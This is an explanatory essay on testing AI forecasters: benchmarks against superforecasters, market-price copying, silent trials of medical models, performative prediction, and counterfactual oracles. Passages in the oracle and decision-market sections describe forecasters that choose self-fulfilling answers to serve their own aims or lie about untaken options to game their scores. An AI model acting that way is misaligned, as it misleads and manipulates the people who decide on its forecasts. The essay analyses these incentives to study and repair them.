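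The humans and the machines also answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later rounds. To compare them, the organisers adjust for difficulty, and on market questions they do so by subtracting the Brier score of the market price itself. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reconstructs the calculation. On the 57 settled questions the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market price 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. The organisers then add the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and convert the result to a scale they call the Brier Index:

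index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + 0.0769)).

This gives the superforecasters 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Perfect foresight would earn 100, and always answering 50% earns 50.

With so few questions, the human figure is very uncertain. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score corresponds to an index of about 73 to 80, so a one-point lead means little. The difficulty adjustment seems to be a smaller problem. It could favour one side if that side got more uncertain questions and markets are easier to beat on those. Dominus found that they are, but that the mix of questions shifts the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

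Early rankings can also be misleading. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by April as more questions settled. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions.

### Copying the market

ForecastBench includes the current market price in its market questions, so models can copy the price, just as they can copy human forecasts in a backtest. GPT-4.5 came close to copying it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

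Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score in August 2026:

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price shown in the question, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, shown the price (median) | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price (median) | 51.5 |

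Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the market price given in the question. A stricter test compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate because it is ten days more recent. After a correction for the number of entries tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

The last row of the table shows that, without a market price, the test models barely beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. This is the table's most worrying result for anyone who hopes to rely on these models where no market exists. But the models generally work without current news, so the figure probably understates what a model with a search tool could do.

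*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from developers of forecasting systems, addresses the same problem by measuring how much a model's forecast improves on the market price when the two are combined. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench and about 371,000 forecasts, the combination assigned the actual outcome a probability only about 0.1% higher, in relative terms, than the price alone did. Newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters improved on the price by about 9% on the same measure, though in a single round. Most of the AI forecasts came from standard models that ForecastBench's organisers run themselves. Specialised systems from outside teams did somewhat better, but the preprint treats that result as fragile. It is therefore strong evidence about ordinary chatbots but weak evidence about systems like Cassi's.

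A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the model copied it, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written reasons mention them. Trading profits are another kind of evidence, because nobody can make money by agreeing with the market. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. This result is encouraging but covers only one portfolio over one summer.

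### A fresh human team

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects to how the comparison measured human forecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It points out that the superforecasters answered in 2024 and that AI systems have improved since. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although research on forecasting tournaments found that teams do better, and they had little opportunity to revise their answers. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that about eight people answered each question, while even a basic commercial job would use at least 16.

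The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human answers get older. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

For each FutureEval tournament, Metaculus already recruits ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, to compete against a team of AI forecasting systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 round, both sides answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them. This meets most of Good Judgment's objections, although a bot that searches the web may still find market prices for similar questions.

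Metaculus scores each question by dividing the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 63%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.63), or about −4.9. Zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for all six rounds that have compared bots with professionals. The last column converts each average back into a ratio.

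| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four rounds. In July 2026 Good Judgment still cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", but neither 2026 round supports that description. The summer result was nearly a tie. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time.

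A small real difference could still exist. The 95% interval for the spring round was −4.87 to 2.37, and Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions of the same kind, instead of 99, to narrow it to one point either side of the average. Individual professionals also did better against the bots than the team result suggests. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

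### Many entrants and one winner

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which is open to people and machines. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, according to the Hindustan Times. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A year earlier, an AI system that Metaculus entered came 37th out of 551.

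The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best, and its scoring favours forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which gives an advantage to AI systems that can reread the news all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, calls such placings "exhibition results" and says they do not prove that AI equals human forecasters.

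Luck is also a problem in any contest with hundreds of entrants. Even if all were equally skilled, one would still finish first and look exceptional. Luck is a less likely explanation for machines taking three of the top five places than for a single win, but how much less likely depends on how many entrants were machines.

After setting aside the ForecastBench entries that were clearly worse than the market, Dominus had 90 left. If none of these had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat the market by luck at the usual threshold. Exactly two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that both deserve to be judged on their own, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which had drawn attention by doing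 well on many of the same questions.

A better protection is to choose the contestants on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus did this in the spring 2026 round of FutureEval. It picked the ten best bots by their scores on questions the professionals had not been asked, then compared the bot team with the professional team on the 99 questions put to both. A bot that was lucky on the first set was no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second. This makes the near-ties of 2026 the best evidence that AI systems can now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters.

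### Sealed answers: protein structures

Predictions can sometimes be tested against an answer that already exists but that hardly anyone knows. Biologists have done this since 1994 with predictions of protein structure, the three-dimensional shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. Every two years, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have worked out by experiment, or soon will, but have not published. Contestants receive only the sequence of amino acids and send back a predicted shape, usually within about three weeks. Independent assessors, who know the contestants only by number, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

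The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the predicted protein chain lies close to its true position. Biologists informally consider a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, far higher than any other team's.

CASP combines advantages of backtests and live forecasts. The organisers don't have to wait years for an outcome, and an answer can leak only from the few laboratories that have it, whereas news of a past election is widely available online. The exposure is also very low, since the laboratories would have done the experiments anyway and nobody takes a drug designed from the predicted protein shape.

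The 2020 contest also included a protein whose structure Andrei Lupas and his colleagues in Germany had spent about ten years trying to work out from X-ray measurements. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, they solved it in half an hour. They used the prediction before anyone knew the structure, but the measurements provided an independent check, because a badly wrong shape would not have fitted them.

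The method needs an experiment that can show whether the prediction was right. Some proteins have no single stable shape, and others can't be measured by any method, so CASP's scores come mainly from proteins whose structures laboratories can determine. People have to assume that AlphaFold is similarly accurate for the rest.

### The questions that nobody asks

Forecasting tournaments select their questions even more heavily. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* asks for questions with an objective answer that a named source will settle by the end of the year. Whether NASA's temperature record will rank 2027 as the warmest year is therefore a better question than whether 2027 will be especially hot. These rules keep scoring fair, but they also mean that live tests establish skill on questions that settle soon and in public, and whose outcomes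 the forecast hardly affects.

Even within those limits, many of the questions are easy. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled. All of ForecastBench's questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas Good Judgment's clients mostly want a spread of probabilities over several outcomes or a range of numbers. The company also says its clients tend to bring problems with little data. No leaderboard measures skill at deciding what to ask, which the company says is part of the work.

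Other questions are missing because nobody can score them in time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) points out that neither researchers nor gamblers want to wait fifty years for a result. It also lists forecasts of what would happen under a policy that may never be adopted, and of AI progress, which the best forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to test because a season of a few hundred questions may not contain a single disaster. A public tournament also can't include questions whose outcomes governments or companies keep secret.

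The tournaments also don't test how well an AI forecasts once people depend on it. A bot's estimate of the oil price in the Metaculus Cup has almost no effect on that price. But a hospital that receives a warning about a patient will try to prevent the predicted outcome, so what happens next no longer shows how accurate the warning was.

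## Hidden-output trials and predictions that change their own outcome

In a hidden-output trial, which medical researchers call a silent trial, researchers run a model on current patients but hide its predictions from everyone who could act on them, so that the predictions don't change the patients' care. They store the predictions and later compare them with what happened. The exposure is as low as in a live forecast, and the model has to work with the hospital's own patients, scanners and files.

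### A model that failed on new patients

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine drains poorly. In some children the swelling goes away by itself, and others need surgery. Doctors usually find out which by repeating ultrasound scans every few months for several years. The model was meant to predict from the ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery.

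The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model told the two groups apart. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random kidney that needed surgery than to a random one that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.90 on old images that the researchers had kept out of training.

The silent trial ran in Toronto from August to December 2020. On 523 new kidneys, the AUC was 0.50, and the model marked all of them as needing surgery. The team suspected the drop came from differences in the new data, which had younger patients, more obstructed kidneys on the right side, and images that looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the model had been trained on JPEG files and the new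 images were PNG files. After the team converted them to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85.

That figure came from the same images in which the team had looked for the fault, so it was not an independent test. The team therefore retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUC was 0.91. The model identified 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and wrongly marked 46% of the rest as needing it.

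The backtest could not have exposed the fault because all the old images were in the format the model was trained on. The fault would have shown up in ordinary use, but only after doctors had read a warning about every child.

### What silent trials measure

Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, used a similar design for a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. Clinicians could not see the predictions, and the researchers scored them month by month. Monthly scores can show whether a model gets worse as patients and procedures change.

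*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials among 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUC and similar statistics. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true on site, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, but Melissa McCradden, who worked on the kidney study, leads a project to write some. She would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

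Deciding what counts as the correct answer can be difficult. In the kidney study, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child ended up having surgery, so the trial partly measured how well the predictions agreed with the surgeons' decisions. If the surgeons had read the predictions, they might have operated on different children.

The main limit of a silent trial is that it validates predictions only when nobody reads them. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a heart attack, and in a silent trial 300 of them have one. The model is perfectly calibrated. Doctors then start reading its warnings and prescribe a drug that halves the risk, so only 150 of the next 1,000 such patients have a heart attack. The model's 30% is now twice the true figure, although the model hasn't changed and its warnings worked as intended. Yet its average Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.15,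 because rarer events are easier to predict.

*AI as an intervention* (2025) limits the role of silent trials to showing how a model performs under conditions that differ from those of its training. There is little evidence about what happens once clinicians see the output. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of medical AI after its development and found 18 that qualified. Only some of these monitored a model in live use, mostly in rich countries and often in radiology.

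### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

Their formal definition starts from the model's settings, θ. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with those settings. An ordinary test uses one fixed distribution for every model. Perdomo and colleagues instead score each model on the distribution it produces, and call its average loss there the performative risk:

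PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the Brier score, and Z is a case with its outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the original model has produced. Their example of a biased coin shows that these properties are different.

Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody reads a forecast. If people read a forecast of 0.5 + θ, the chance of heads becomes 0.7 + εθ, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With ε = 0.1, three forecasts stand out:

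| Forecast | Chance of heads once people read it | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct if unread) | 72% | 0.2020 |
| 72.2% (stable) | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 75% (optimal) | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

A forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 75% when the chance is 72.5%. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly wrong, but it also pushes the coin's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The Brier score is proper when forecasts can't affect outcomes, but here it rewards an inaccurate forecast.

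Developers often respond to changing outcomes by retraining a model on the latest data. With this coin, retraining would move the forecast from 70% to 72%, then to 72.2%, where it would settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and outcomes change little enough when the model changes, but that it may never settle otherwise.

A forecaster whose predictions influence outcomes can pass every calibration test on the data it produces and still be a poor guide, because its forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Perdomo (2025) proves this in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* and traces the broader problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert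 Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence outcomes and still match them on average. Perdomo shows how to find calibrated forecasts efficiently, provided that outcomes stay within a fixed range and the forecaster may choose partly at random.

In an extreme case, people might trust a forecaster so completely that any probability she states becomes the true one. Every forecast she could make is then calibrated. If she always says 50%, nobody can fault her from the resulting data, but her expected Brier score is 0.25, the worst she could get. She would have scored a perfect 0 by saying 0% or 100%.

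### When harm improves the score

A model can also get better test results because acting on its predictions harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helps and now treats only the others.

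The following table uses invented numbers, with 100 patients of each kind. The model was trained on the old records, so it predicts a 60% chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for the others.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
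| Model's average Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Both measures of performance improve because 20 more people die. Calibration does get worse, since the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving and only 20% do. But the heart model's calibration also got worse, because using it prevented heart attacks. A change in calibration therefore shows that patients' outcomes have changed, but not whether the model helped them.

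van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simple setting, in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups. If the model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different treatment that makes no difference. A model whose calibration survives its own use is therefore useless for choosing treatments in this setting.

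The paper's 2023 version recommends testing whether using a model helps by randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This trial measures the outcomes that matter, but it requires caregivers to rely on the predictions, so it exposes patients to the model's errors much more than a silent trial does.

Similar problems arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If a model predicts that people who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, they stop receiving ECMO. The treatment may later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital will have no data to show it.

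*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. When doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies, so a mistaken prediction looks the same as a correct one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that the problem exists even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway dies because of the withdrawal, so the death isn't evidence that the prediction was right.

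A silent trial would not fully solve this, because it removes only the model's own influence. Doctors would still withdraw life support from patients they expected to die. If the hidden model also predicted that those patients would die, its predictions would be counted as correct even when the withdrawal had caused the deaths.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle applies the idea of a silent trial to training, because it can earn a reward only when a random erasure has hidden its answer.

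Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the consequences by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. For the most profitable company, the oracle learns to answer 25. Announcing this answer changes the profit to

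0.7 × 25 + 0.6 × 25 = 17.5 + 15 = 32.5.

Announcing 32.5 instead would produce 37, and announcing 37 would produce 39.7. A forecast x matches the outcome it produces only if x = 17.5 + 0.6x, which gives x = 43.75.

In the simulation, the error on erased answers fell to zero, but the error on published answers did not. The oracle was working as intended, since 25 is what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. An investor who wants to know what it will earn after the announcement needs 32.5. Anyone who knows how people respond to forecasts can calculate the second figure, but finding out how they respond requires publishing forecasts and watching the results.

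If the oracle were rewarded for published answers, 43.75 would earn a perfect score, although the company would have made only 25 without the prediction. Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted oracle that predicts share prices. If it predicts a rise, people buy, and if it predicts a fall, they sell. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy can't determine which one the oracle should announce, and it might choose the one that serves some aim of its own. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, use causal diagrams to show that erasure removes the incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions.

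Erasure has practical drawbacks. If the system erases one answer in 100, people must ask 100,000 questions to obtain 1,000 scored answers. They must also not ask an erased question again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to an erasure by putting the question to a second oracle, the first oracle may predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would be tempted to do this, or to ask the same oracle again in different words.

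They also point out that two companies with separate oracles could bring self-confirming forecasts back. Suppose that in the profit example people always read one oracle's answer when the other's is erased. Each oracle then does best by answering 17.5 plus 60% of the other's answer. This holds for both oracles only when each answers 43.75, even though each is rewarded only when its own answer is hidden.

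Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle that chooses the answer that would be most accurate in an imagined world where its screen stays blank. People in the real world always see an answer, so the oracle never observes what follows a blank screen and has to infer it, perhaps from occasions when people saw the answer to an unrelated question. This design might give the oracle the right incentive, but without real erasures there are no unread answers to score.

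### Forecasts with conditions attached

Sometimes no forecast can be correct once people read it. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many COVID-19 cases above 50%, and distancing always works. The cases then occur if the forecast is low but not if it is high.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) avoids this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each response. "Many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home before the government acts, conditioning on the government's decision is not enough.

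Even when the condition holds, ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads her to the better action and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A dishonest forecaster can improve his expected score to 0.19 by forecasting 20% for the better action and 25% for the worse, so that she picks the worse one. His false forecast is never scored, because nobody observes the outcome of the action not taken. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard proper scoring rules cannot guarantee honest forecasts if people may respond to the forecasts in any way at all.

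They offer two repairs. The first rewards the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the manager, and adds a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the manager to a worse one. In the example, let a success be worth 1 and the accuracy bonus be 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). The forecaster then earns an expected 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 by being honest and about 0.41 by lying. This repair assumes that the manager always picks the action that looks best according to the forecast, and that whoever sets the reward knows a lower bound on the difference in expected benefit between actions. It also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, whereas Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that has none.

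The second repair removes the reward for making events easier to predict. In the expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², a forecaster who can influence the true chance, q, can improve the first term without making the forecast, p, more accurate. Boeken and colleagues therefore score only the second term. They estimate it from n cases in which people took the same action, using the observed frequency q̂:

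(q̂ − p)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in q̂. If 15 of 100 patients have a heart attack after a forecast of 30%, the estimated penalty is 0.0225 − 0.0013 = 0.0212. The penalty detects the error even though the Brier score improved. But the method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action taken, so it can't be used for one-off events. If several forecasts would each confirm themselves, they all have an expected penalty of zero, so the method gives no reason to prefer the one that is best for people.

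### When the gap is small enough to ignore

For many questions, a forecast that was accurate when nobody read it will be equally accurate when people do. Publishing a forecast of rain, for instance, does not affect the rain. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that even when publication does affect events, a question remains safe if the best answer stays the same. For example, if an oracle names the share that would have risen most anyway, buyers may push its price even higher, but the answer is still right.

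Short-term forecasts can also help. Boeken and colleagues mention that some COVID-19 forecasters kept to periods too short for new health measures to have much effect on the figures they were predicting.

If publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event by d, a forecast that was correct before publication becomes wrong by d, which adds d² to its expected Brier score. A shift of two percentage points adds 0.0004, too little to matter in most comparisons. A shift of six points adds 0.0036, slightly more than the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters. But if one forecast in 100 shifts the chance of its event by 50 points and the other 99 have no effect, the average increase is only 0.0025, even though anyone who relied on that one forecast was badly misled.

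Researchers can measure a forecast's effect on its own outcome by showing forecasts in some randomly chosen cases and hiding them in others. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call the difference between outcomes with and without a model in use its deployment effect. They point out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues can't define this effect because it covers only models in use. Erasures, the cases where the answer is hidden, would provide the comparison if operators also recorded what happened after people read an answer.

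Such a measurement can become outdated because a forecaster with a good record gains trust and therefore influence. If greater trust in the oracle raised the weight on its prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 in the profit simulation, an announcement of 25 would produce a profit of 40 instead of 32.5. The self-confirming forecast would rise from 43.75 to 175.

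## Predicted effects of actions: borrowed experiments and observational data

Hiding a forecast stops it from changing events, but it doesn't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. A hospital deciding whether to give a drug to every patient needs to know the recovery rate under a policy it has never tried. Its records show only what happened when doctors chose whom to treat. A model can predict the outcomes in those records as well as possible and still be wrong about the recovery rate under the new policy.

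### Two models with the same score

Suppose doctors treat half of the patients with a disease, and 70% of the treated patients recover, compared with 50% of the untreated patients. Two models explain this differently.

- In the "effective drug" model, treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 70%.
- In the "useless drug" model, treatment does nothing. Half the patients have mild cases, of whom 80% recover, and half have severe cases, of whom 40% recover. Doctors treat three-quarters of the mild cases and a quarter of the severe ones.

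The useless drug model gives a recovery rate of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% for treated patients and 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50% for the others. If the records don't mention severity, both models therefore make the same forecast for every patient, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.23. They disagree only about what would happen if the hospital changed its policy:

| Share of patients who recover | Doctors choose, as now | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats no one |
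|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Useless drug | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Models that predict the same observations are observationally equivalent. Data from a million more patients would not distinguish these two models, and neither would a live forecast or a silent trial, because their forecasts will stay identical as long as doctors choose patients in the same way.

### What observation leaves open

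In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that this problem arises for every system that a structural causal model can describe. Such a model has background factors, each with some probability, and a set of functions that determine everything else. In the useless drug model, severity is a background factor, and separate functions determine who gets treatment and who recovers. An intervention replaces one function and leaves the others unchanged. For example, "treat everyone" replaces the doctors' choice with a constant yes.

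The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such systems into three layers:

| Layer | A question about the drug |
|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How often do treated patients recover? |
| Intervention (doing) | How often would patients recover if the hospital treated everyone? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Would this patient, who died untreated, have lived with treatment? |

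According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the answers at one layer almost never determine the answers at the layer above. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. For every causal model, another one matches it on all possible observations but gives a different effect for some intervention.

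Experiments have a similar limit when the question is what would have happened to the same people under a different action. In an invented example, Bareinboim and colleagues consider patients who went untreated and died, and calculate that only about 2% of them would have lived with treatment. No experiment could measure this figure directly, because those patients can no longer be treated. Someone deciding whether to adopt a plan needs to know what it would cause, but usually doesn't need answers of this kind.

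The theorem limits what people can conclude from observations alone, but it doesn't prevent an AI from predicting the effects of actions correctly. A language model's training data includes reports of many thousands of experiments, so its information isn't purely observational. Still, a good score on passive forecasts is not enough to show that the model predicts these effects correctly.

### Assumptions that close the gap

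Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem shows that causal conclusions need some causal knowledge to start from. They stress that it does not make such conclusions impossible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

In the hospital example, it would be enough to record severity and to know that nothing else influences both treatment and recovery. Researchers could then compare patients with equally severe disease. If the drug is useless, 80% of mild cases recover with or without it. To predict what would happen if everyone got treatment, the researchers average the results for treated patients, weighting each group by its share of all patients:

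0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

This is the correct answer, but the records can't confirm the assumption behind it. Doctors might also prefer to treat patients who look strong, which the records wouldn't show. Adding more measurements makes a hidden factor less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Researchers can sometimes work out part of the causal structure from the data if they assume that separate influences never cancel out exactly. In parts of physics and molecular biology, they know the mechanisms well enough to calculate the effect of an intervention directly. A randomised trial needs the weakest assumption. If a coin decides who gets the drug, neither severity nor anything else about the patients can have influenced the choice. However, a trial requires someone to carry out the intervention.

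### Forecasts for options that nobody takes

In Boeken and colleagues' example, a forecaster can improve his score by lying about the better option so that nobody takes it. The gain can be much larger than in their example. Suppose option A would succeed 60% of the time and option B 5% of the time, and a manager always takes the option with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets A chosen and has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who reports 0% for A and 5% for B gets B chosen and has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie gives the forecaster a record that looks excellent and cuts the manager's chance of success from 60% to 5%.

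Researchers first studied this problem in "decision markets", which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on the result of each option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and bets on the other options are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. If an expert who knows that solar's true chance is only one-third corrects the forecast, the company will choose wind and she will earn nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, which she knows is the worse investment, and she can expect to profit from her correction.

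A better scoring rule alone cannot solve this. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose an option has no chance of being chosen and two experts disagree only about that option. Their disagreement can never affect a score, so any given report has the same expected score for both. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and it can't be the honest opinion of both.

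The result is nearly as strong for a single forecaster advising a decision maker directly. There are exceptions, but Chen and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to the forecast is enough to produce a case where every option must have some chance of being chosen.

### Randomising, and what it costs

The other half of the proof gives a repair. The decision maker chooses partly at random and divides the score by the probability of the option she took. Suppose the manager takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster then has an expected score of

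0.9 × (0.24 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 ÷ 0.1) = 0.2875.

A forecaster who reports 0% for A gets B chosen 90% of the time. But in the remaining 10% of cases the manager tries A, and his false forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.6. His total is

0.9 × (0.0475 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 0.6475.

A forecaster now does best by reporting honestly. The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same score as if the manager tried every option, and she gains nothing by influencing the manager's choice. Chen and colleagues compare the method to exam marking by a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if he might mark any of them and the ones he is less likely to mark count for more.

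The manager pays for this honesty by sometimes taking an option that she has good reason to think is worse. She can do so less often, but that has its own costs:

| Chance of taking the worse option | Extra failures per 1,000 decisions | Multiplier on its score | Decisions needed to test it 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.55 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

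As the chance shrinks, individual scores become more extreme. If the scores are payments, the most the decision maker could owe grows without limit.

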